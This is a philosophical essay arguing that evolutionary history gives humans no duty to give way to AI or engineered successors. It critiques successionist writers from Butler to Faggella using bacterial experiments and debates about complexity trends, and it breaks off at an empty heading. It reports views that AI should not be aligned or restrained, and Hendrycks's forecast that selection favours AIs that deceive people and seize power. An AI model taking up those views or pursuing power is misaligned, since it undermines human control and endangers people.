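# Does Evolution Oblige Humans to Give Way to Successor Beings?

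## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Successionism is the view that it would be good or right for successor beings to replace humans. Successor beings are artificial or biologically altered beings that would take humanity's place as the most capable agents on Earth. Current versions of the view mostly concern artificial intelligence, though some people with similar hopes look to engineered descendants or a merger of humans and machines.

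Successionists argue, among other things, that evolution has produced more and more capable creatures, that machines that outthink humans come next, and that humans should therefore make room for them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose attendees belong to a subculture that regards AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution". Its members think it wrong to restrain the machines, or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct as a result. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), which opposes the idea, states it more gently, saying that once machines do everything better, holding them back looks selfish and seems to interfere with "the next stage in a natural unfolding".

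A good deal here depends on what "evolution" means, so the biology comes first.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the conditions for it as the biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments, and parents pass on the difference, so the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed too. Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged pups, so after enough generations most of the wolves have long legs.

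Bacteria make a better example, because biologists can observe the whole replacement. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, traced one in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Twelve populations founded from the same ancestor had grown for 20,000 generations in a broth that contained the sugar glucose as food. In one population, the team found a mutation that added a single letter of DNA near genes for building the cell wall. When they put only that mutation into the ancestor, the altered bacteria competed about 5% better than the original. They then checked stored samples from earlier generations. None of the 51 bacteria tested from generation 500 had the mutation, but 14 of 31 had it at generation 1,000. By generation 1,500, 29 of 30 had it, so the fitter strain had almost entirely replaced the older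 one.

Replacement can happen much faster than that. *Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Long-Term Serial Passage in Complex Medium* reports that bacteria with certain mutations outnumbered their parent strain by about 10,000 to 1 after three rounds of growth, each four days long.

"Fitter" in these sentences means only having greater expected success in leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* starts from the definition that *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a better than even propensity to leave more offspring than *y*. The definition uses "propensity" because if "the fittest" simply meant "those that left the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. A propensity can go unrealized, as when a fit animal has bad luck and dies childless.

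The definition needs refining, because a simple count of offspring can mislead. Suppose every member of one line has two offspring each year, while every member of another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both lines average two a year, but over two years the steady line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the erratic line by only 1 × 3 = 3. Philosophers still disagree about the right general formula.

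The *E* is still necessary, however. When Stanek and colleagues tested their mutation on other foods, the strain that won on glucose had a fitness relative to the ancestor of 0.95 on glucosamine and 0.97 on mannose, so it would have lost on both. Which strain is fitter can also depend on how common each one is. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports tests of five early mutations from the same long-running experiment, including one near the same cell-wall genes. Biologists had thought all five were always beneficial, but the tests showed that frequency had pervasive effects on fitness.

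Winning does not even have to leave the population better off. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that the evolved bacteria in the long-running experiment beat their ancestor when the two share a flask, yet yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger. She illustrates this with an invented case in which a million of each strain share a space that holds two million, and the newcomer has a 70% advantage. After one bout there are about 1,259,000 newcomers and 741,000 of the old strain, so the total is still two million. Once the old strain is gone, each newcomer replaces itself with only one descendant on average, because the 70% was an advantage over the old strain.

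Fitness is not a measure of worth. A biologist who calls one strain 5% fitter than another means that it will outbreed the other when grown on glucose.

### Four things "giving way" could mean

The argument concludes that humans ought to give way, and people use that idea for at least four different things.

The mildest form of giving way is not resisting successors. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 talk in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI, while also picturing humans and AIs working together peacefully. Handing over control goes further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns of an ideology under which humanity would let AIs set its goals and not only do its work. Giving way could also mean ceasing to have human children. A reader's reply to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*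 imagines someone who comes to regard an AI as his descendant and lets it carry on "instead of having biological children". It could also mean accepting human extinction. The Vox reporter sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Any of these can happen without the others. People could hand over government to machines and go on raising families under it. They could stop having children in a world without advanced machines. Not resisting might lead to extinction or to comfortable coexistence, depending on what the successors are like. An argument that supports the mildest sense may therefore not support the others, and it's easy to move from one to the next without noticing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay on how such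 ideas spread, describes a shift of this kind: successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, then argue as if they had shown that whatever succession is likely to happen by default would be good.

The older strain in the flask competed until it lost, so it did not give way in any of these senses. When Stanek and colleagues matched bacteria from generation 1,000 against each other, those with the extra letter had an advantage of less than 1%, far below the 5% they had over the ancestor. The team attributes the smaller advantage to useful mutations that the bacteria without the extra letter had picked up themselves.

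### Prediction, valuation, permission, obligation

Writers on succession often fail to distinguish four claims: that successors will prevail, that it would be good if they did, that humans may give way, and that humans ought to give way. The first is a prediction, the second a value judgment, the third a permission, and the fourth an obligation, which means that humans who refused would be doing wrong. Much of the evolutionary argument's appeal comes from confusing these claims.

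Predicting an outcome doesn't settle whether it would be good. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes roughly the forecast that a successionist would make. He argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, and that humanity could lose control of its future. But he thinks this would be a catastrophe, and the last part of his paper discusses how to counteract it by shaping what AI agents want, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Someone who shared all his forecasts but welcomed the outcome would disagree with him only about values.

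Thinking an outcome would be good is also different from thinking anyone must bring it about. It would be good if a healthy stranger gave a kidney to someone who needs one, but most people would deny that the stranger must. So even someone convinced that a world of successors would be better than a human one needs a further argument to show that humans are obliged to produce it, particularly if doing so would end their own existence.

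Permission is the weakest of the moral claims, and it matters here mainly as permission to refuse. If humans are obliged to give way, they are not permitted to refuse, so a critic needs to show only that humans may resist their successors, not that they must. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes both claims, telling its readers that they are "allowed – even obligated" to protect themselves. If they are allowed to, that is enough to defeat the evolutionary argument.

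### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, the argument is this:

1. Evolution moves towards more capable beings.
2. Successor beings are its next step.
3. What evolution moves towards is good, or ought to be furthered.
4. So humans ought to give way.

The first two lines describe the world, and the last tells people what to do. Someone could accept both descriptions in full and still consistently hold that humans should oppose the next step with everything they have. Hendrycks, who accepts something close to the forecast, says nearly that. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* uses evolution itself to argue for a preference for humanity. It starts from the idea that evolution made living things into self-improvement machines, and its argument is meant to persuade even someone who cares only about intelligence, whatever its form. Since writers derive opposite duties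 from the same history, each must be adding something to it.

The argument has the same gap when applied to the flask. Selection on glucose moves towards better competitors for glucose, and the strain with the extra letter was the next step, but nobody concludes from this that the older strain had a duty to let itself be replaced.

One could object that the example is rigged because bacteria can't have duties. That's fair, but we can add someone who can. Kokko notes that the laboratory has regularly frozen samples and that the bacteria revive when thawed. Imagine a technician who, at generation 1,000, could thaw the ancestor and give it a flask of its own, or throw out the newcomers. Throwing them out would ruin an experiment, which gives her a good reason not to, but that reason comes from the experiment's value. The 5% advantage gives her no reason either way. Humans, unlike bacteria, can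 weigh reasons and so can have duties, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to give way to their successors.

The argument then depends on (3), a bridge premise, which links a fact about evolution to a claim about what is good or what ought to be done. Philosophers have been suspicious of such links since David Hume and, later, G. E. Moore. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that uses evolution to argue for caution about building general intelligence, considers the objection that the evolutionary record shows what has happened but not what should happen. It replies that it uses evolution only to dispute the other side's factual claim that general intelligence helps its possessors survive. That seems a legitimate way to use evolution in an ethical dispute, and it needs no bridge premise. The argument for giving way needs one because it concludes that humans have a duty.

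Premise (3) also has two readings. It may mean only that what evolution moves towards is *good*, in which case the argument still needs a step from "this would be good" to "humans must bring it about, whatever they lose by doing so". Or it may mean that what evolution moves towards *ought to be furthered*. The obligation then follows directly, but only because the premise already contains it, and a doubter will ask why anyone should accept that premise. Even then, it is unclear which kind of giving way would follow. People might further evolution by building successors, and they and their children might then live alongside those successors for as long as they liked.

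The factual premises also have weaknesses. "More capable" in (1) is not what biologists mean by "fitter", and the winning bacteria were only better at competing in a particular broth. "Next step" in (2) suggests that evolution follows a single path, but the other eleven populations, which started from the same ancestor and lived in the same conditions, never acquired a similar mutation in that region, even after 20,000 generations. Machines also don't breed, though Hendrycks argues that selection can still act on them because AI systems vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. A successionist who uses "evolution" in a broader sense, such as the development of the universe as a whole, avoids the question of whether machines count but can no longer cite the biology of wolves and bacteria as evidence for (1).

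Two variants of the argument try to reach the same conclusion in other ways. The first holds that succession is inevitable and that resisting it is therefore wrong. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, takes this step in a single sentence, calling AI the "inevitable next big step" and concluding that people should embrace it. The second holds that evolution exposes the preference for humans as mere bias. This is similar to the charge of "speciesism" (weighing a being's interests by its species alone) that the Google co-founder Larry Page made against Elon Musk in 2015. The first variant's bridge premise is that it is wrong to resist what nobody can stop, and the second's is that a preference deserves no weight once evolution has explained it.

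## How evolution is used in arguments about posthuman futures

Few of the people associated with this argument have written down all four of its lines. They usually make a forecast, show whether they like it, and leave readers to work out what follows. Finding out who claims that humans have a duty to give way requires identifying what each author predicts, values and wants people to do.

### Butler's war on the machines

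The English writer Samuel Butler made this forecast as early as June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. He made it in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to the Christchurch *Press* in New Zealand, signed "Cellarius" and collected in *Canterbury Pieces*. A 1935 newspaper article on Papers Past, also titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, ranks the letter as the most notable of his pieces for the *Press*. Butler later developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

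Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. Its most primitive member is the lever, and among the lever's most advanced descendants is the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Watches are smaller descendants of clocks, which may one day go extinct like the dinosaurs. He thinks "subservience to the use of man" has played the role among machines that natural selection plays among living things. This is closer to breeding, and by itself it would only produce more useful machines. His argument that machines will succeed humans also depends on his claim that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which will be to them what intellect has been to humans.

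Butler expects that humans will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thinks people will live rather well, because machines will treat them kindly in return for being fed, repaired and helped to reproduce. He also expects machines to have better characters than people, free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. He says no truly philosophic mind can doubt that machines will one day rule.

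Butler then calls for "war to the death" against machines, saying that everyone who wishes the human species well should destroy every one of them. If someone objects that this has become impossible, he answers that the objection only proves how far machines have already enslaved humans.

He grants more than most successionists ask for. His successors are stronger and better behaved than humans, their arrival is certain, and the humans under them are comfortable. He still draws the opposite conclusion, out of a loyalty to his own species that he doesn't defend. The letter is at least partly a joke, so we shouldn't expect a considered moral theory from it, but its forecast doesn't contradict its call to arms.

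Two years later Butler used the same biology to reach a different conclusion. In "Lucubratio Ebria" he describes machines as extra limbs that humans have added to their bodies. A person with tools is a "vertebrate machinate mammal", so there is no rival species to fight. Whether machines look like successors or like part of humanity depends on what the author counts as part of an organism, and evolution is compatible with both views.

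### Moravec, Minsky and the mind-children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the modern version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988), where he forecasts a "genetic takeover". The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things to copy themselves were clay crystals, and that organic molecules which grew up around the clay later began to copy themselves without it. In Moravec's account, humans are like the clay. They already keep much of their culture outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and machines do more every year to maintain it. Once machines can handle their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement, culture can evolve without human biology, passing from one generation of machines to the next.

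This mechanism would also work if the newcomers were worse than what they replaced, because a takeover requires only that they stop needing their predecessors. Moravec also expects the machines to become ever more capable, but he has to argue for that separately, using what he calls a "loose parallel" between robots and animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compares industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power within the decade should make reptile-like machines possible, and that robots that learn like mammals would follow over the next half century.

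Engineers partly created the parallel themselves. *The Age of Robots*, another of Moravec's essays, describes robotics as imitating the evolution of animal minds, helped by peeks at the "back of the book", meaning the nervous systems and behaviour of real animals. If engineers copy the sequence deliberately, the resemblance reflects their methods and is only weak evidence that evolution was heading for robots.

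Moravec's advice to humans is mostly about what attitude to take. *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile by Charles Platt, reports his view that robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life. Moravec wasn't worried, because he thought the robots would love us, and he asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". He also complained that the human body is badly suited to doing science, since people die soon after they begin to understand anything. That complaint is inconsistent with the view that whatever evolution produces is good.

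*No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's review of *Mind Children*, describes Moravec's forecast as a branching in the tree of life, with an empire of inorganic life splitting off from the organic one. This image fits the biology better than a ladder does. It is also less threatening, because an old branch can keep growing beside a new one. If the old branch declines, the cause must be something more than the branching itself, such as competition for the same resources.

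Other writers have been blunter than Moravec. The critic in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, whose book *Beyond Humanity* predicts that "a better and more competitive organism" will crowd humans out. The critic calls such writers "extinctionists" and says that they present the end of biological humanity as an evolutionary imperative, or else as something that rivals will bring about if "we" don't. Either way, the critic sees no evolutionary reason for a species to help with its own extinction, and thinks the machines should at least have to prove their superiority first. When The New Atlantis turns to why these authors think humans *should* be replaced, the reasons turn out to be suffering, death and desires that bodies can never fully satisfy. Those are reasons about welfare, and they'd be as strong or as weak if species had never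 evolved at all. (The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement on grounds that do without evolution.)

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, makes the gentlest of these forecasts. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with ways natural selection has served individuals badly. Living much longer than it takes to raise the young usually brings little reproductive advantage. Minsky's example is an octopus that stops eating after spawning and starves. With a certain gland removed, it keeps eating and lives twice as long.

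Minsky proposes that people gradually turn themselves into machines by swapping failing organs for artificial ones, adding accessories to their brains, and eventually replacing the brain itself. He wants this to make people wiser as well as longer-lived. He cites experiments in which nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information per second, which comes to roughly three billion bits over a century of twelve-hour days, or less than a compact disc holds. He sees no point in asking whether machines will replace us, because he doesn't think in terms of "us" and "them", and he borrows Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for our successors.

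Further development would run on what Minsky calls "unnatural selection", in which designers can follow explicit plans and pass what one generation has learned directly to the next. Biologists trained themselves for a century to keep both ideas out of their explanations, so Minsky is quite open that this process differs from Darwin's and that people would choose the goals.

Marvin Minsky comes closest to asserting a duty in the closing lines of "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" He answers that they will, but that they will be our children. He writes that we owe our minds to all the creatures that ever took part in the struggle of evolution, and that "our job" is to see that their work does not end in meaningless waste. The biologist Julian Huxley had earlier given humanity the similar job of directing evolution.

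Taken literally, Minsky's claim is that we owe a debt to dead animals, and it's hard to say what would repay it. An octopus, for example, wasn't working towards anything beyond its own life and young. Even if humans do have a job to keep evolution's work from coming to nothing, they could do it by surviving, keeping their libraries and raising children who read them. The job would require successors only if human life were bound to come to nothing without them. Minsky does fear that human intellect has reached a plateau, but that is a separate claim, and he supports it mainly by asking whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes.

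### Complexity, energy and the cosmos

More recent writers often use "evolution" for the development of the whole universe. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis does so in *The Artilect War* (2005), where he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly superior to human ones. "Cosmists" will want to build them, as a kind of religious project and as humanity's contribution to the development of the universe. "Terrans" will want to stop them, because artilects might wipe humans out. De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war that kills billions of people. He leans towards the Cosmists himself, though he says the prospect of this war horrifies him.

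De Garis's Terrans accept the same forecast of godlike machines as his Cosmists, but they would go to war to prevent it from coming true. In this they resemble Butler's well-wishers of the species. De Garis presents the decision to build such machines as a moral choice that people will have to make, and he wouldn't expect a war over it if he thought the facts about cosmic evolution settled the matter.

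Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, asks for less. He holds that the universe moves from simplicity towards greater complexity, that AI is a further step in this process, and that advanced AIs will spread through space, where most of the resources are, and largely lose interest in humans. He thinks people should see themselves as a stepping stone and be content with a small role. He is asking for an attitude, and people who lack it wrong nobody. Under his forecast, humans would also have little to give up, since AIs that get their resources in space wouldn't need anyone to vacate the Earth.

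Larry Page does seem to argue from evolution that people should not hold back digital life. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in California. Tegmark sums up Page's position as the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them, the outcome will almost certainly be good. Page thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and would have to do so in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and at times Page accused him of being a speciesist.

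"Natural" and "desirable" are separate claims, and Tegmark's summary doesn't argue that one follows from the other. Page's other reasons don't depend on naturalness either. If the outcome will almost certainly be good, that is the reason to welcome it, and Musk's question was the right one to ask. However, this is Tegmark's account of a conversation at a party, so it would be unfair to treat it as Page's considered case.

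Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, replaces biology with thermodynamics. Its founding texts date from 2022, and its best-known author is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He draws on the biophysicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. England starts from a standard result of statistical physics. If a system in contact with surroundings at temperature *T* passes from one microscopic state to another and releases heat *Q* as it does so, then

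P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases heat of 10*kT* is thus about 22,000 times likelier than its exact reversal. England's proposal is that matter with an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy, because the steps that got it there are so hard to undo. Living things may be one example.

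The e/acc writers base a programme on this. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization capture and use energy on ever larger scales, and they declare no special loyalty to biological life. But the formula applies to bonfires and hurricanes as well as to minds, since all of them dissipate energy. Accelerationists don't seek more hurricanes, so they must value intelligence, growth or consciousness for some other reason, which they could give without mentioning heat.

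Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, comes closest to stating a duty outright. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks creating one should be the moral aim of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. He held symposia on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025 and in New York that September. The New York symposium is the one Vox described.

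Faggella also tells an evolutionary story, in which life has acquired new powers from simple sea creatures to humans and should go on acquiring them. But he requires the successor to be conscious and able to keep expanding what life can do. He worries that competing companies will build something that is neither, and he favours international coordination to prevent this. An unconscious machine that outcompeted humanity would be just as much a next step in evolution as a conscious one, so his reason for rejecting it doesn't come from the evolutionary sequence. His argument depends on his standard for a "worthy" successor, and the history of life serves mainly to make the idea of further change seem familiar.

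### Who asserts a duty

| Author | Predicts | Values | Asks of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863) | Machines rule and keep humans as domestic animals | His own species, although he thinks machines will have better characters | Destroy every machine |
| Moravec | Culture passes to machines that maintain and reproduce themselves | Continued growth of knowledge and mind | Think of the machines as offspring |
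| Minsky | People turn themselves into machines, part by part | Long life and greater wisdom | See that evolution's "work" isn't wasted |
| De Garis | A war over whether to build artilects | Godlike minds, weighed against billions of human lives | Face the choice, with his own leaning towards building |
| Schmidhuber | AIs spread through space and lose interest in humans | Rising complexity | Be content with a small role |
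| Page, as Tegmark reports him | Digital life spreads through the galaxy | The spread of life, whatever it is made of | Don't stop or enslave digital minds |
| Verdon and e/acc | Civilization captures ever more energy | Growth and intelligence | Speed up, and don't restrain AI |
| Faggella | Posthuman intelligence takes over sooner or later | Consciousness and expanding powers | Build only a worthy successor, then let it lead |

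Four of the eight assert a duty, because they treat refusal as wrong. Butler's is a duty to fight. The other three are Page, whose charge of speciesism accuses people like Musk of a moral fault; Verdon, whose movement tells people what to work for; and Faggella. The remaining four offer a forecast and recommend an attitude. Minsky is a borderline case because he writes of "our job", but he doesn't mention giving way as part of it.

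Of the three who ask humans to make room, Page wants people not to resist, Verdon wants them not to slow things down, and Faggella wants them to hand over control once a suitable recipient exists. None of them asks people to stop having children. Acceptance of extinction appears in these texts more as an attitude than as a request, as when Moravec is unconcerned about the end of the soap opera. Nobody on the list argues that humans must do any of this simply because evolution is going that way. Each adds a value, such as consciousness, complexity, good outcomes or growth, and a reader who accepts the forecast but dislikes it would have to be persuaded by that value.

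### The debate on biological enhancement

People have also long used evolution in arguments about altering humans, where they have been more explicit about what they take from it.

The philosopher John Harris argues in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that people should replace natural selection with deliberate selection, using genetic and other technologies to make people healthier, longer-lived and more intelligent. He thinks that parents and societies sometimes have a duty to enhance, but he bases this duty on benefit and harm, much as one might base a duty to vaccinate. He treats evolution as a slow and careless process that humans can now improve on, so the fact that selection produced a trait does not count in its favour.

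One of Harris's remarks comes close to the succession argument. He is glad that our ape ancestor didn't preserve herself at our expense, and he hopes that we won't stand in the way of something better either. But everyone is glad of the history that produced them. If an ancestral ape had kept her lineage exactly as it was, apes able to reflect could be just as glad of her. Our being glad also doesn't show that our ancestor would have been wrong to choose differently, particularly since we are her descendants and she lost nothing by having us.

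The political theorist Francis Fukuyama uses evolution for the opposite purpose. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come more from genes than from environment. He thinks human rights rest on this shared nature, and he wants governments to regulate biotechnology to protect it. He values what evolution has already produced, whereas a successionist values where it is supposedly going. Both positions need a further premise to connect facts about evolution to claims about value. A critic can ask Fukuyama why rights should depend on traits that selection happened to favour, since many of them are nasty.

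Part of his answer is that the traits depend on one another. In a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy* he suggested that people who were never aggressive couldn't defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. These claims about human psychology may well be false, but if true, they give a reason for caution that doesn't require evolved nature to be sacred.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned that sort of caution into a procedure in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), which proposes an "evolutionary heuristic" for judging enhancements. The first step is to ask why, if the proposed change would be an improvement, humans haven't already evolved that way. Someone who can't answer should suspect hidden drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

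- Conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, and is less so for people with supermarkets.
- Selection and people value different things. Contraception lowers the number of one's descendants, and many people are better off for it.
- Selection couldn't get there. The change might lie beyond what biology can build, it might require passing through stages that were worse than the starting point, or there might not have been enough time.

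Minsky's octopus shows how this works. Removing the gland that makes it starve doubles its life, so the challenge is to explain why it hasn't evolved to do without the gland. If an octopus that has spawned can do little more for its descendants, living longer would be good for the octopus but would hardly increase its fitness, so selection would hardly favor it. With that answer, a vet who cared about the octopus could remove the gland with more confidence. Minsky's claim about self-repair gets an answer of the third kind. He says that animals never evolved the error-checking found in computers because perfect correction would stop mutation, and lineages that couldn't mutate would fail to adapt.

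Bostrom and Sandberg's heuristic is advice about risk. They think evolved traits deserve some respect from anyone about to alter them, but they don't say that those traits are good or that people should further evolution. A person can follow the heuristic while wanting things that selection never favoured. It has little bearing on succession, because it can help people anticipate what might break when they redesign a human being, but not decide whether humans should make way for a machine.

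### How common succession arguments are

The writings above come from people who sought out the subject. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often such arguments come up in public discussion of AI risk. It analyses the Lex Fridman podcast, on which technologists and academics talk for two or three hours. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes and identified 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. A revision of September 2026 raised the number of conclusions to 1,943, of which 209 concern existential risk.

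Language models did most of the coding. In the first version, one model split the transcripts into single-topic segments. Two others independently extracted each speaker's conclusion and the premises behind it, and the first model compared their answers and decided on a final one. All three agreed at least 75% of the time on every task. The models labelled each premise by type, such as factual, causal or moral, and recorded whether the speaker had stated it or left it implicit. For the revised version, Truong and colleagues also list the lines of reasoning behind the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and give the number of individual arguments ("chains") that follow each.

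Under existential risk, they sort the arguments by five questions, one of which is whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. That question accounts for 36 of the 216 chains listed, 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic, but many of these have little to do with succession. For example, the largest optimistic group consists of six chains about AI saving humanity from threats such as nuclear war.

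The arguments that do forecast replacement are all on the pessimistic side, though the forecast itself resembles Moravec's. In seven chains, six speakers argue that AI will make humans obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth, in some cases as the next stage of development. In two more, one speaker argues that competitive selection will favour artificial minds. Another two contain the claim that machines will outlast fragile biological humans over cosmic time. Together these are 11 of the 216 chains, or about 5%.

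Some optimistic lines of reasoning do lean toward succession. Four speakers say that machines can carry Earth's life and legacy into space even if biological humans die, and one describes AI as an extension of life's resistance to entropy. The most successionist argument in the list comes from one speaker, who reasons that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen because the AI would probably have some higher purpose. But this argument only compares two disasters, and no line of reasoning in the list includes a duty to give way.

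The guests of one podcast are an unusual sample (about 88% of the speakers in the first version were men), and someone who privately welcomes human extinction may not care to say so to a large audience. The sample does include people with such sympathies, since Verdon and the investor Marc Andreessen, another prominent accelerationist, were both guests. The study's handling of values is a more serious problem. In the first version, speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each speaker reasoned coherently. A premise linking evolution to duty is the sort that a speaker would leave out. When someone says only that AI is the next stage of evolution, a coder can add "and that would be good" or "and that would be terrible", though the speaker may not have decided which.

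## Whether evolution moves towards better beings

Someone who calls AI the next stage of evolution usually assumes that the earlier stages led upwards, but "upwards" is ambiguous. It may mean that later organisms are more complex or more capable than earlier ones. This is a claim about the history of life, and the change from single cells to octopuses, crows and people seems to support it. "Upwards" may also mean that later organisms are better, either better off themselves or better to have in the world, which fossil evidence cannot settle. The first claim is partly true, though not in the way the argument for giving way requires. The second has much less support.

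### A rise that nothing pushes

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known reason for doubting the first claim. He pictures a drunkard staggering out of a bar, between the wall of the building and the gutter. Each stagger is as likely to take him one way as the other, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Gould thinks the history of complexity went much the same way. Life had to start about as simple as a living thing can be, so lineages had almost no room to become simpler and plenty of room to become more complex. A few became much more complex, but most did not, and bacteria are still by far the most numerous organisms.

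A small calculation shows the effect. Start with 16 lineages at level 0, the lowest possible complexity. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one level with equal chance, except that a lineage at level 0 stays put when its step would take it lower. The expected numbers are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
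| After step 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After step 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The mean has risen from 0 to 1, although no step favoured complexity. Lineages above level 0 moved up eight times and down eight times, so the whole rise comes from lineages at level 0, which can go up but not down. At each step the mean rises by half the share of lineages at level 0, so the rise slows as lineages spread out, and the fourth step adds less than 0.2.

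The two lineages at level 3 matter most for succession, because humans are supposed to be in their position. Each is as likely to drop to level 2 next as to reach level 4. A historian at level 3 could trace her ancestry back, find three upward steps in a row, and conclude that they had been directed towards producing beings like her. She would be wrong, and she would have no more reason to expect successors at level 4 than at level 2.

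Biologists have made her mistake with horses, which were once a textbook example of steady growth in size. Horse fossils go back 55 million years, and body size hardly changed for the first 35 million. After that, some lines grew, some stayed about the same and some shrank. If only a dwarf line had survived, nobody would tell the story of the ever-larger horse. Even a real rise in average size needn't mean that large animals did better. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with a hypothetical group that starts near the smallest possible size for its members. The group's average size rises as new species form, whether or not being large helps.

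Gould's argument assumes that complexity has a minimum and that, away from that minimum, increases are no more common than decreases. Few dispute the first assumption, but the second is an empirical claim that could be false.

### Passive and driven trends

In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) calls a trend of Gould's kind "passive". In a "driven" trend, increases outnumber decreases within lineages. Both kinds of trend can produce the same average. Without a floor, 16 lineages with a two-in-three chance of moving up at each step would also average level 1 after three steps. So the rise in average complexity doesn't show that anything favoured it.

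McShea describes two ways of telling driven trends in complexity from passive ones. One is to look at the simplest members of the group. If they have become more complex too, the trend was probably driven, but if they haven't, it could be either kind. The other is to compare ancestors that were well above the minimum possible complexity with their descendants, and count the increases and decreases in complexity.

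Both tests need a measure of complexity. McShea's counts the different types of parts or interactions in a system, whether or not they do anything useful, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. He has good reason to ignore usefulness, because researchers who build their measure around human abilities will find humans at the top and learn nothing from it. He also separates four kinds of complexity, depending on whether the measure counts parts or interactions and whether it includes levels of organization. An animal could score high on one kind and low on another.

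The evidence McShea reviews is patchy. The number of cell types in the most complex animals rose early in the past 540 million years or so, though biologists may have found more types in humans because they have studied human cells more closely than those of other animals. Swimming arthropods acquired more kinds of legs for about half of that period and then levelled off. For a while even the simplest of them became more complex, which suggests a driven trend. The bones of the spine differ more from one another in mammals than in fish, but comparisons of ancestors with descendants showed no bias towards increase. Corals became less colonial on average. Most of the groups showed some rise, but McShea suspects that researchers tended to pick groups in which they already expected one, and he recommends "emphatic agnosticism".

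Some evidence since 1996 favours a push towards complexity. The biologist Sarah Adamowicz and two colleagues reported in 2008 that specialisation among the limbs of crustaceans had increased independently in many lineages, which looks like a driven trend. But such a trend doesn't have to produce anything useful. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that parts which start out alike tend to become different simply because accidents accumulate in each of them separately. The pickets of a new fence look the same, but after some years of weather each has its own stains and cracks, which makes the fence more complex in this sense but no better.

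So premise (1) of the argument for giving way, that evolution moves towards more capable beings, needs cutting down. The most complex and intelligent organisms alive today surpass anything that lived a billion years ago. That is compatible with there being no general tendency at all, and it gives no reason to expect that whatever led to humans will carry on past them. (Schmidhuber's claim that the whole universe moves towards complexity would need evidence of its own.)

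### Three better cases for progress

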